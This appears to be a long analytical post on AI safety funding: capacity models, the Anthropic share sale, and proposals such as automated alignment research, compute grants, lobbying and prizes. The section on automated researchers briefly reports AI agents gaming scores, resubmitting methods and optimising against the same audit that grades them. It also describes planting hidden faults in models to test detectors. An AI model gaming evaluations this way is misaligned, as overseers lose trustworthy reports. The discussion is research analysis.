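In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan. By Olson's count, roughly 3% of the people at four AI companies work on safety. If the target applied to staff as well as budgets, those companies would need about 3,700 safety staff, ten times as many as now. They could get part of the way by reassigning engineers, and they could move computing to safety work very quickly. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing it had secured by then to one kind of alignment research over four years. Research leaders are harder to reassign because few people at the companies have the relevant experience.

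If AI companies doubled their research spending next year, a target set as a share of that spending would double too, even though the number of experienced safety researchers would be the same. The reason for such a target is that safety work should keep up with what it is meant to make safe. That is sensible, but choosing a third instead of a quarter or a half is a judgement about priorities.

Coefficient Giving similarly compares AI safety funding with the $9 billion or more a year that goes to climate philanthropy. Even if the two dangers were equally bad, equal budgets would be best only if money reduced both at about the same rate. One field might have many good unfunded projects while the other had few. The comparison is stronger evidence that donors have neglected AI safety than that the field should receive $9 billion a year.

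### Why a target can't measure capacity

None of these calculations accounts for how many people can lead an AI safety research team or how long it takes to train another, so each would give the same result whether the field had ten researchers or a million. Jones's calculation uses the size of the risk, the value of life and the effect of spending. The other two targets are based on someone else's budget.

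At the earlier figure of $320,000 per person, $9 billion would pay for about 28,000 people and $310 billion for about 970,000. The field now has between 1,100 and 1,400 people. Some of the money could go to things that need fewer specialists, such as computing or promises to buy safety products, but that wouldn't close such a large gap soon. If the field could use all of this year's $1.85 billion well and its capacity grew by 50% a year, it would be able to use $9 billion a year in about four years and $310 billion a year in 12 to 13 years, while Jones's money is meant for the next ten years.

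Much of the spending in Jones's figures might never reach a research organisation. In the Covid comparison, the 4% of GDP was mostly the cost of shops and offices doing less business. The equivalent for AI would include the income companies lose by releasing a model later or leaving out a dangerous feature. A government could impose costs like those in a single year, with few additional safety researchers. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) nonetheless presents Jones's figures as a funding gap of more than a thousandfold (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). A donor who read them that way might expect grants to achieve what only regulation or delay can.

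A need-based target can still affect what a donor should pay for. If the risk is large and spending reduces it, each additional good researcher is worth a great deal, which justifies expensive ways to get more of them. Suppose a donor thinks a year's work by an experienced research manager is worth $3 million to society. Paying someone $600,000 a year to leave a technology company and manage a safety team would then be well worth it, even though the same money could employ nearly two people at the usual cost.

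## The Anthropic share sale and a model of the field's capacity to 2035

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation's stake, they are the largest source of money that could reach AI safety in the next few years. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

### What the listing made available

Three large blocks of Anthropic shares could go to charity. The table shows their value at the offer price, using share counts and estimates from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

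| Block of shares | Value at $83 a share | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | no timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges, with company matching | $66 billion | by 17 May 2027 |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | some around May 2027, the rest by 18 November 2027 |

Anthropic has given 5% of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund, a company it owns outright. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, with workers whose jobs AI disrupts as the main example. Anthropic will keep safety research in-house because it also has commercial value, so little of the $70 billion looks likely to reach AI safety organisations outside Anthropic.

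The employees' money is more promising. About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones. Canelakes reports a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in $53 billion of matching shares, at a share price of $95. That is 2.3 matching shares for each pledged share, so about two-thirds of the pledged shares must qualify for the higher rate. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so the average pledge among the half who pledged is almost $9 million before matching.

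The seven founders have promised 80% of their 1.69 billion shares, but Anthropic's stock market filing calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The value of the pledged shares also changes quickly. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the share price from Anthropic's last private funding round. A month later, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price.

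The founders can give away most of their ordinary shares and still keep control, which removes one common reason for holding on to shares. Together they hold just over half the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and a founder who keeps only 2% of their ordinary shares still helps decide how those votes are cast.

### From a pledge to a grant

For now, a lock-up stops most holders from selling. It lasts up to 180 days for employees and up to 365 for founders, though both periods could end sooner after Anthropic publishes quarterly results. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees also can't give away most of their shares before the spring.

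After the lock-up ends, the money still has to go through several steps. Suppose an early employee pledges $1 million of shares. The company adds $3 million, and all of it goes into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and pays charities later, with no deadline. If the donor gives away 20% of the account in the first year and a third of that goes to AI safety, the field receives about $267,000, which is less than the $320,000 a small nonprofit spends to employ one researcher for a year.

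The 20% is close to the average for such accounts. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), Americans hold over $300 billion in donor-advised funds and pay out around a quarter of it each year. But an average can include a lot of idle money. Suppose half the money is in accounts that pay out 40% of their balance each year, and the other half is in accounts that pay out nothing. The overall rate in the first year is 20%. After five years, charities have received only 46% of the original money, ignoring investment returns, because the active accounts are nearly empty and the idle ones are still full. If every account had paid out 20% of its balance each year, charities would have received 67%.

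People who know these donors disagree about which kind of account they will have. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, told Pollard that young AI workers would give faster than earlier donors, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expects more urgency, but notes that few technology executives have ever "actually managed to empty the safe".

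Donors then have to choose causes. Pollard's article describes global health and animal welfare charities that are preparing for Anthropic money, and the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one founder will soon donate to a government savings scheme for children. If employees' donations and the matching shares came to $13 billion a year (20% of $66 billion), each tenth that went to AI safety would be $1.3 billion a year.

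### How much for all causes

The best-known estimate of the total comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* by Nan Ransohoff (2026), who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. It adds together about $220 billion held by the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from its employees. If the donors aim to spend 10% of this $370 billion each year, their annual target is $37 billion. If both companies double in value and the donors aim for 15%, the target is over $100 billion.

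Ransohoff wrote in May, when private investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion and the Public Benefit Fund didn't exist. Ransohoff assumed the founders owned 13% of the company. They own about 10%, based on the share counts in the October filing, but the higher share price more than makes up for the smaller stake. With the values in the table above and Ransohoff's figure for OpenAI, the total is about $470 billion, and 10% of that per year is $47 billion.

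The payout rate is much less certain than the total. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, debated it in July with Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, in a discussion the magazine Asterisk published as *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Reich pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth, even rich people who gave tended to give only 1% to 1.5% of their fortunes a year. At those rates, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce about $4 billion to $6 billion a year for all causes.

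However, Reich and Ransohoff are partly describing different things. As I read it, Reich's rate describes what rich people give out of their whole wealth, and Ransohoff's describes what charitable funds pay out of money already set aside. The OpenAI Foundation's shares belong in the second group, as do shares held in donor-advised funds. The founders' shares are still private property, so the historical rate of 1% to 1.5% is a fair warning of how little they might give.

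Berger thought 10% was "not a crazy assumption", but stressed that both the values and the rate were very uncertain, especially for the first few years. He was also less worried than Reich about donor-advised funds, because their payout rate is about four times that of a typical private foundation. Reich replied that the industry doesn't publish figures for individual accounts, and that busy young donors would be tempted to leave their money in the funds while they decided what to do with it.

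Reich also said the estimate might be too low, because donors who expect AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years should give much faster than 10% a year. Manheim made a similar argument about the OpenAI Foundation. I find Reich's argument more convincing for founders, who can hire people to give the money away, than for employees with demanding jobs.

Some causes could use sums like these quickly. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* collects articles by the think tank's staff. One argues that donors can spend $50 billion a year effectively, and another proposes developing and rolling out new vaccines for the poorest countries. The organisations that would deliver those vaccines already employ very large numbers of people, whereas AI safety has no comparable workforce.

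### Chuzeville's model

In *AI safety philanthropic capital* (July 2026), Pierre Chuzeville tries to estimate how much of these totals would go to AI safety. He describes his model as a scenario for others to criticise and improve, not a forecast. The model follows money through the steps described above (when owners can sell, how much they pay out, and which causes they choose) and compares the result with an estimate of the most the field could realistically use well.

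The main result includes only two sources of money, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. Together they offer AI safety $0.41 billion in 2027 and $6.84 billion in 2028, and the yearly amount then stays nearly flat until 2035. The field can use only $0.92 billion in 2028, and about $20 billion has gone unused by the end of 2032. Capacity catches up with the yearly offer in 2033, and by 2035 the field could use $14.86 billion a year, more than twice what the two sources offer.

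The founders contribute $3.68 billion of the yearly offer, or 4.7% of their $78.3 billion pool. The OpenAI Foundation contributes $3.17 billion, or 1.4% of its $221.5 billion. Chuzeville therefore expects each dollar held by Anthropic's founders to provide more than three times as much AI safety funding a year as each dollar held by the foundation. A donor who pays out 10% of their assets a year would match the founders' rate by giving 47% of that payout to AI safety.

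The growth in capacity follows from the figures for 2028 and 2035:

yearly growth = (14.86 ÷ 0.92)^(1/7) − 1 = 49%

If the field grew at exactly this rate every year, the results in billions of dollars would be:

| Year | Offered | Usable | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6.84 | 0.92 | 5.92 |
| 2029 | 6.84 | 1.37 | 5.47 |
| 2030 | 6.84 | 2.04 | 4.80 |
| 2031 | 6.84 | 3.03 | 3.81 |
| 2032 | 6.84 | 4.51 | 2.33 |
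| 2033 | 6.84 | 6.71 | 0.13 |
| 2034 | 6.84 | 9.99 | none |
| 2035 | 6.84 | 14.86 | none |

The unused money for 2028 to 2032 totals $22 billion here, slightly more than the $20 billion in Chuzeville's original model, so capacity in that model must grow a little faster at first and more slowly later.

Even once the field can use all the money offered each year, it still has to use what was left over from earlier years. At steady growth, it would have $3 billion of spare capacity in 2034 and $8 billion in 2035, and would finish using the earlier money only in 2036. Some of the money offered in 2028 would wait eight years, though it could earn investment returns in the meantime.

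The model's results after 2028 depend heavily on the growth rate. The next table keeps the yearly offer at $6.84 billion and starts from the same $0.92 billion. It also lists parts of the field that have grown at about each rate.

| Growth a year | What has grown about this fast | Capacity catches up | Unused money by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | technical safety staff, 2010 to 2025 | 2039 | $44 billion |
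| 25% | AI safety researchers, by Kidd's estimate | 2037 | $38 billion |
| 40% | all full-time staff, 2022 to 2025 | 2034 | $26 billion |
| 49% | Chuzeville's capacity | 2033 | $22 billion |
| 100% | mentors at MATS, 2022 to 2026 (94%) | 2031 | $14 billion |

Even if capacity doubled every year, more than two-thirds of the money offered between 2028 and 2030 would have to wait.

### More money, or less

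Anthropic's founders are now worth more than Chuzeville assumed in July. If the pool is $112 billion instead of $78.3 billion and the same fraction goes to AI safety, the founders would offer $5.3 billion a year, raising the total on offer to $8.4 billion a year. At 49% growth, the field's capacity would catch up with that total in 2034, a year later than with the smaller pool, and $32 billion would have gone unused by then. The field couldn't use any of the founders' extra money before 2034, when its capacity would first exceed the original total of $6.84 billion a year.

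Chuzeville's main result also leaves out Anthropic's employees, whose pool the model cautiously estimates at $10.9 billion. With company matching, that pool now appears to be $66 billion. If AI safety received 4.7% of it each year, the rate the model uses for the founders' pool, it would get another $3.1 billion a year, and capacity wouldn't catch up with funding until 2035. Employees can move their shares about six months before the founders can move most of theirs, so the jump in funding may begin in 2027.

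The money on offer could easily fall short of $8.4 billion a year. Chuzeville warns that both main sources depend on shares in AI companies, and that the prices of these shares tend to move together. TNW adds that a fall in AI shares would cut the budgets of the organisations that scrutinise AI companies just when scrutiny was most needed. But if both companies lost half their value and the donors kept giving the same proportion of what remained, the offer would still be $4.2 billion a year, more than four times what the field could use in 2028.

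A low payout rate would make much more difference. Suppose the $8.4 billion reflects donors who give away 10% a year. If they gave 1.5%, the upper end of Reich's historical range, AI safety would receive about $1.3 billion a year. Capacity would catch up in 2029, and less than $0.5 billion would ever go unused. Whether the field has far too much money or about enough therefore depends more on how fast the donors give than on the share price.

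Nobody has much evidence about that behaviour yet. The founders have only just become able to plan for a sale. The OpenAI Foundation has promised at least $1 billion for all its causes in a year, less than a third of what Chuzeville expects it to give to AI safety alone from 2028. The foundation would have to give far more to AI safety within two years for that part of the model to be right.

### Whether $0.92 billion is too low

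At first sight, Chuzeville's starting point looks much too low. Chuzeville estimates that the field will be able to use $0.92 billion in 2028, but Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

Part of the conflict comes from what each figure covers. Chuzeville puts "strict AI safety" at $0.22 billion in 2025, whereas Manifund's funders gave about $0.57 billion that year. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for AI consists of commitments, some of which will pay for work in 2027 and 2028. TNW reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion to all causes this year, about half of it to GiveWell's recommended charities. That would leave only about $1 billion for AI and all its other causes, including farm animal welfare. Either the plans grew after Berger gave the $2 billion figure, or the $1 billion for AI includes some work in related fields.

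One way to compare the figures is to apply Chuzeville's growth rate to Manifund's broader total. Chuzeville's figure for capacity in 2028 is 4.2 times actual funding in 2025, which implies growth of 61% a year. Starting from Manifund's $0.57 billion, the field could then use $0.9 billion in 2026, $1.5 billion in 2027 and $2.4 billion in 2028. Donors' expected commitments of $1.85 billion for 2026 are twice what the field could use that year, but about what it could use in a year and a half at the average rate for 2026 and 2027.

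This calculation treats 2025 funding as the most the field could have used that year. Coefficient Giving has since found much more that it wants to fund, which suggests that the field could have used more. So the broader figures are probably still too low.

My rough estimate starts from 2026 instead. The field can probably use between $1 billion and $1.85 billion that year, where the higher figure is all the committed money and the lower one assumes that much of it is for later years. If capacity then grows by 40% a year, as the full-time staff did from 2022 to 2025, the field could realistically use at most $2.0 billion to $3.6 billion in 2028. If funders offer $8.4 billion a year, capacity would reach that amount between 2031 and 2033, which is sooner than in Chuzeville's model. Most of the money offered in 2028 would still have to be held for later years.

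### What supports the growth rates

Chuzeville says that every headline figure is based on a source or an explicit assumption, but the post gives no evidence that a research field can expand its capacity by 49% a year for seven years. NIH, admittedly a much larger institution, had serious problems after growing by only about 15% a year.

The best evidence from AI safety itself is the 40% yearly rise in full-time staff, which isn't far below 49%. But this is only a headcount, and doesn't show whether the newcomers' work met any funder's standard. The field also started small enough to recruit heavily from researchers already interested in the subject.

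The $6.84 billion in the model would employ about 21,000 people at $320,000 each. The field's staff would have to grow by about 50% a year from now to reach that number by 2033.

The field could spend the same amount with fewer people if each one used more money. If the cost per person rose by 10% a year, perhaps because researchers ran larger experiments, spending could grow by 49% a year while staff grew by 35%. If staff grew by only 21%, the cost per person would have to rise by 23% a year to keep spending growth at 49%, and would more than quadruple in seven years. Computing might explain such a rise, but so might higher pay for the same work, as in Goolsbee's study of physicists.

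The supply of managers is an even bigger obstacle. In the earlier example of trainees becoming mentors after four years, the number of mentors grew by only 14% a year. Capacity can grow faster than that while the field can recruit experienced people from universities and industry. I don't know of any estimate of how many would be willing to move, and 49% growth probably requires thousands.

### Whether money can speed up growth

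The argument for expecting a slow expansion is that organisations can't hire a second layer of managers before they have a first, and a person who starts training in 2028 won't be an experienced research leader in 2030, however much the training costs. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and doesn't happen automatically. On this view, donors should release their money gradually because the field needs until the early 2030s to expand.

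The opposing view is that capacity depends partly on how much donors spend to build it. For example, recipients need mobile phones to receive payments from GiveDirectly, the cash transfer charity, so a shortage of phones could hold up a large expansion. GiveDirectly spent months looking for such obstacles and raised money this year to build a supply chain for phones costing about $15 each. If the expected donations arrive, it will be able to use them sooner.

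Research leaders take longer to produce than phones, but the same idea applies. Suppose AI safety's capacity would grow by 25% a year without extra effort. Donors then use a fixed share of each year's capacity for building more of it, by training managers and starting organisations, and the result appears three years later:

capacity this year = 1.25 × capacity last year + share spent on building × return × capacity three years ago

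Here the return is the yearly capacity that each dollar of building eventually adds. If donors put a fifth of the field's capacity into building, the long-run growth rates are:

| Yearly capacity added per dollar | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| none | 25% |
| $0.50 | 31% |
| $1 | 36% |
| $2 | 44% |

So donors could speed up growth a lot if building works well. Even at a return of $2, they would have to put slightly more than a quarter of capacity into building to reach Chuzeville's 49%.

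Nobody has measured the return, but existing programmes give some idea of it. A MATS fellow who takes the extension costs at most about $115,000, excluding housing and staff. If 80% of fellows go on to work in the field, each new researcher costs $144,000 to train and can then use $320,000 a year. Each dollar spent on training would therefore let the field use another $2.20 a year, or somewhat less once housing and staff are included. This holds only if somebody can hire and supervise the new researchers.

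The field is short of the people who can build its capacity. The example therefore counts capacity building as a use of the field's existing capacity, rather than as something donors can buy with the billions left over. A donor who offered $5 billion for training in 2028 would soon run out of teachers. Recruiting managers from outside takes less time from people already in the field, so it may be the best use of a large early budget.

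I think the reply is right that capacity isn't fixed, and the slow view is right about the next two or three years. If the lag is three years, capacity-building that starts after the founders' lock-up ends in November 2027 won't add much before the end of 2030, while work that starts now could help in 2029.

Anthropic's employees and founders mostly can't pay for that yet, but other donors can. Berger argued in July that donors with money available now should spend faster, to fill gaps before the new money arrives and to build the organisations that will use it. For example, a funder with cash could pay for an organisation's expansion in 2027 and ask an Anthropic donor to take over the grant in 2028.

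This arrangement would be risky while the pledges are revocable. If the new donor gave less than expected or took an extra year to decide, the organisation would already have hired people it could no longer pay. The first funder would need to keep enough in reserve to support the organisation for another year or two.

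## Proposals to spend billions without many more specialists

If donors offer AI safety billions of dollars in 2028, they will have to hold most of it back while the field trains managers and research leaders. Some people suggest buying things that need fewer of these specialists, such as computing power, advertising and protective equipment. Such purchases could use a lot of money, but some other shortage soon limits most of them.

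### AI models as safety researchers

AI models can already do some safety research at low cost. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with only a much weaker one as its teacher, a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five more days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

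The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the copies had used to develop it. But the method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the system the company uses to train its commercial models.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, ten common faults to fix, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five copies worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model on one chip for about 30 minutes, and received a score based on three to five tests. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the small model's original score and a perfect one. They also helped on a test the copies had never seen, and on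 larger models.

These methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers. The comparison favours the AI, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is much more encouraging than the April trial on a commercial model. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve the score on the same automated audit that produced the 65%, so the real improvement may be smaller. The paper's later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes its findings more fairly.

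Running one copy cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. The $4 leaves out the chips used for training, which the April figure of $22 includes. The copies worked for at most 2,400 hours on the ten faults, which comes to less than $10,000 at $4 an hour. Research this cheap can't use up billions of dollars unless donors find thousands of equally clear problems or pay for much bigger experiments.

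### Grants of $100 million for computing

*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, argues for the bigger experiments. It wants funders to aim for $1 billion to $50 billion a year across the field within two or three years, and to promise in advance that they will quickly expand any automated project that works. It gives an example with three grants:

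| Grant | Computing | Staff and other costs | What the team must show first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | a plausible method that could use more computing |
| $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | some measure of safety that improves with spending |
| $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | the measure keeps improving at the larger scale |

One such project might use AI to search other models for dangerous behavior. Another might create millions of examples of AI misconduct and train monitoring systems on them.

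At $320,000 per person, the $8 million in the last row would pay for 25 people. If they spent the grant in a year, each would use about $4.3 million, over 13 times as much as someone at a small research nonprofit. Ten such teams could therefore use more than $1 billion a year with only 250 people.

The measure may improve while the models get no safer. The post acknowledges this risk and recommends stopping any project where it happens. Giving the money in stages is sensible, because a funder who stopped before the third grant would have lost at most $19 million of a possible $127 million. But someone still has to notice that the measure no longer reflects safety.

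The price of computing could also rise. If one advanced chip could do the work of a software engineer, companies might pay more than $250,000 a year to rent it, about 15 times a recent market price. At $250,000 each, $1 billion would rent 4,000 chips for a year instead of 60,000.

The philosopher Will MacAskill argues that large donors should mostly invest their money until AI can fully replace human researchers. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* reports his estimate that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and argues for 30% to 50%. One reason is that other future donors also own shares in AI companies. If those shares rise tenfold, a patient donor will have ten times as much money but won't provide a larger fraction of total donations.

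MacAskill is probably right that the same research will take far less human time later. But future AI systems that do research will be more useful if people have already built good tests for their work, and MacAskill agrees that spending now to make later gifts more effective is often the best option. Donors therefore have a strong reason to pay for those tests before they buy AI labour in bulk.

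### Checking the results

The ten experiments by Chen and colleagues produced 1,601 methods. Paying a person $150 an hour to spend an hour reviewing each one would have cost about $240,000, roughly 25 times as much as running the AI. These reviews were unnecessary because the tests picked out the best methods automatically. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In most of them, the AI had resubmitted the same method, which could get a higher score by chance.

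Many important safety questions have no such test. Researchers can measure whether a model lies in an experiment, but they have to judge whether a more capable model with real power would lie too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and that having AI do the research could make those mistakes harder to find. Training a model to produce work that reviewers approve teaches it to avoid the errors they notice but leaves the ones they miss.

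Copies of the same model may also share blind spots. Suppose they run ten studies, each with a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten studies are wrong is about one in ten million. If the errors all come from one shared assumption, the chance is still 20%. Funding a hundred more studies with the same flaw would make a donor more confident without improving safety.

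AI can do some of the checking, but not yet well enough. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested whether AI research agents could locate cheating in research, and found their performance inadequate. It also found that people were still pivotal in directing agents that create new tests, especially in coming up with ideas. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that starting from a human idea didn't improve their results. Their agents already had tests to aim at, so the two findings are consistent if people are most useful in deciding what to measure.

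Evidence from other sciences also suggests that checking AI output takes up part of the time AI saves. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average, according to *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (Campus Technology, 2026). *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 89% of these scientists spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

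About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Participants were recruited through online panels, which may have attracted unusually frequent AI users. Many of the delays involved laboratory work, which most AI safety research doesn't need. Someone who spends a quarter of the saved time on checking still keeps the rest. The survey shows that checking already takes a noticeable amount of time, but not that it has cancelled out the benefits of AI.

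Checking becomes a tighter limit as AI takes over everything else:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (human time still needed ÷ human time needed before)

Suppose people spend 100 hours on a project, including 20 hours of checking. If AI does the other 80 hours' work instantly, the same people can finish five times as many projects. If the AI's work takes twice as long to check as a colleague's, they can finish only two and a half times as many. Buying more computing won't change either number, because the limit is the time people have for checking.

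Better ways of checking research would help the field use more money without many more specialists. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that software for verifying proofs has removed a critical bottleneck in mathematics. AI safety has no equivalent for most of its questions, so donors may get more from paying for new tests and monitoring tools than from buying AI labour. Experienced researchers are needed to design the tests, but they can use one good test to judge thousands of AI experiments.

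### Public campaigns and lobbying

Donors who want better AI laws can buy services from industries that already employ plenty of skilled people. A major film can cost $200 million to $300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign spent $1.1 billion. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* put expected spending on the 2026 US elections at $20 billion. Campaigns to persuade the public could therefore spend billions of dollars in an election year without taking many people away from research.

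Americans tend to support AI safety rules when pollsters ask, but few treat them as a priority. In the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, voters ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues. Supporters of a mass campaign hope to turn this mild approval into votes and calls to Congress. They also want to work with groups that already have complaints about AI, such as parents worried about chatbots and workers afraid of losing their jobs.

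Attention is harder to buy than airtime. The documentary *The AI Doc* had an Oscar-winning director and good reviews, but it took only about $713,000 at US cinemas, or roughly 64,000 tickets. *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media, reached a far larger audience through Netflix. The comparison suggests that a donor should arrange distribution before paying for production, though two films can't show how well a campaign would work. One sensible proposal is to spend $1 million on six months of trials, then use the results to plan a $100 million campaign.

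US law restricts which money can pay for this. Charities can fund films and public education but not candidates, and a charity that opts for the fixed limits on lobbying can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, whatever its size. 501(c)(4) organisations can lobby without limit, and super PACs can spend as much as they like on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. But donors can't take a charitable tax deduction for gifts to either, and money in donor-advised funds can't pay for election campaigns.

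Most of the money Anthropic's employees have pledged, including the company's matching shares, therefore can't be spent on elections. Anthropic's founders can still spend their own money on them. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on every dollar given to charity, giving $1 million to a political group costs as much as giving $1.54 million to a research charity, so each dollar given to the political group has to do about one and a half times as much good to be worthwhile.

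Some advocates believe that AI safety research has plenty of money while lobbying has very little. The AI industry spent about $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, one of the main groups lobbying for AI safety, spent $310,000. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a whole industry against one organisation, and Anthropic has also given $20 million to Public First, which supports AI regulation. But the largest safety donors give through foundations that can't fund campaigns, so it is plausible that good political projects lack money more often than good research projects do.

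The claim that research has plenty of money is less convincing. MATS still turns away people its mentors want, and many research groups could use more computing power. An individual donor could reasonably favour lobbying because few others can pay for it, without believing that another dollar for research would be wasted.

The next limit is trust, and *We need unhobbled donors* points out that lobbying groups may need years to earn it. Money from Anthropic's founders or the OpenAI Foundation could make it harder to earn.

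### Prizes and advance market commitments

Unlike a grant, a prize pays only if someone succeeds, so the funder doesn't have to choose the right team in advance. This saves grantmakers' time and lets unknown people compete. In 1996, the Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private spacecraft that could reach space twice within two weeks. It attracted 26 teams, which together spent more than $100 million before one won in 2004.

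That is a bargain for the sponsor, but not necessarily for society, since the 25 losing teams also spent money and time. The same would be true of an AI safety prize. It could draw in mathematicians and software engineers from other fields, but it would worsen the shortage of researchers if 26 existing safety groups spent a year on the same puzzle.

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product once it exists and meets a set standard. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among young children. Manufacturers feared that if they built factories, poor countries would be unable to pay enough to cover the cost, so the donors agreed to add a subsidy to the price of the first doses.

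Suppose a factory costs $500 million and makes 200 million doses, each costing $2 to produce and selling for $3. The manufacturer earns back only $200 million and loses $300 million. If donors add $3.50 to the price of the first 100 million doses, the manufacturer earns another $350 million and makes a profit of $50 million. The donors pay nothing if the manufacturer never delivers a vaccine.

By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one. These vaccinations may have saved about 700,000 lives. But companies were already testing suitable vaccines when the donors made their promise, so the scheme is good evidence that a guaranteed market can pay for factories and cheap supply, but weaker evidence that it can lead to a scientific discovery.

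Frontier, which Stripe launched with other companies in 2022, takes on more technical uncertainty. It promised to buy $925 million of permanent carbon removal by 2030 from companies whose methods were mostly small-scale and expensive. It agrees on a price per tonne and pays most of the money only when a company delivers.

These schemes are large by the standards of AI safety, but they spend slowly. The vaccine commitment comes to about $115 million a year between 2007 and 2020, and Frontier's to about $100 million a year. Spending $1 billion a year would take roughly ten schemes of that size.

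It would also take ten safety products that a contract could describe. A contract can require a vaccine to prevent a disease, or specify carbon removal in tonnes, even if some methods make the tonnes hard to measure. Some safety tools could be specified in the same way. Donors could offer to subsidise the first sales of a secure computing system that withstands a set number of professional attacks, or of a device that lets countries verify each other's use of AI chips.

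A contract could also reward software that finds hidden faults in AI models. The judges might secretly train 100 models, give half of them a dangerous habit, and pay for any tool that correctly sorts at least 95. A tool that passed would be useful, but it might detect only the kinds of faults that people plant and miss those that arise by accident in a far more capable model.

Donors most want a very capable AI that will never seriously turn against people, but nobody can yet write a contract for that result. Any available test is only a proxy for it, and a large prize gives entrants a reason to exploit the test's weaknesses. Hidden tests and delayed payment would reduce this problem. Prizes therefore look promising for tools and clearly stated technical problems, but they can't replace researchers who work out what the right problem is.

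### Equipment, cyberdefence and insurance

Donors can limit the damage from the misuse of AI models instead of making the models safer. Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, wants to fund protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical treatments that would help against many pathogens, because nobody knows which one an attacker might create with AI's help.

Buying equipment can use a lot of money quickly. At an assumed price of $30 each, reusable masks for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Replacing a tenth of them each year would then cost only $150 million a year. The buyers would need factories, warehouses and agreements with employers, but few AI researchers. The next limit might be whether workers can get the masks within days of an outbreak and are willing to wear them for long shifts.

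Cyberdefence is similar. Large companies can pay to protect themselves, so Zaremba would concentrate on important organisations with less money. A donor could pay for AI tools that look for weaknesses in hospitals' and water companies' software. But someone still has to fix those weaknesses, and a small hospital may have one overworked technician who can't install hundreds of updates without interrupting care. The money would probably do more good if it also paid for people to install the updates.

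Pathways AI suggests using the OpenAI Foundation's wealth for reinsurance, which is insurance for insurance companies. Many insurers don't yet offer policies for AI-related losses, partly because a single disaster could produce huge claims. A foundation could promise to cover the largest losses from cyberattacks or AI systems that act against instructions, which might persuade insurers to sell policies to hospitals and local governments.

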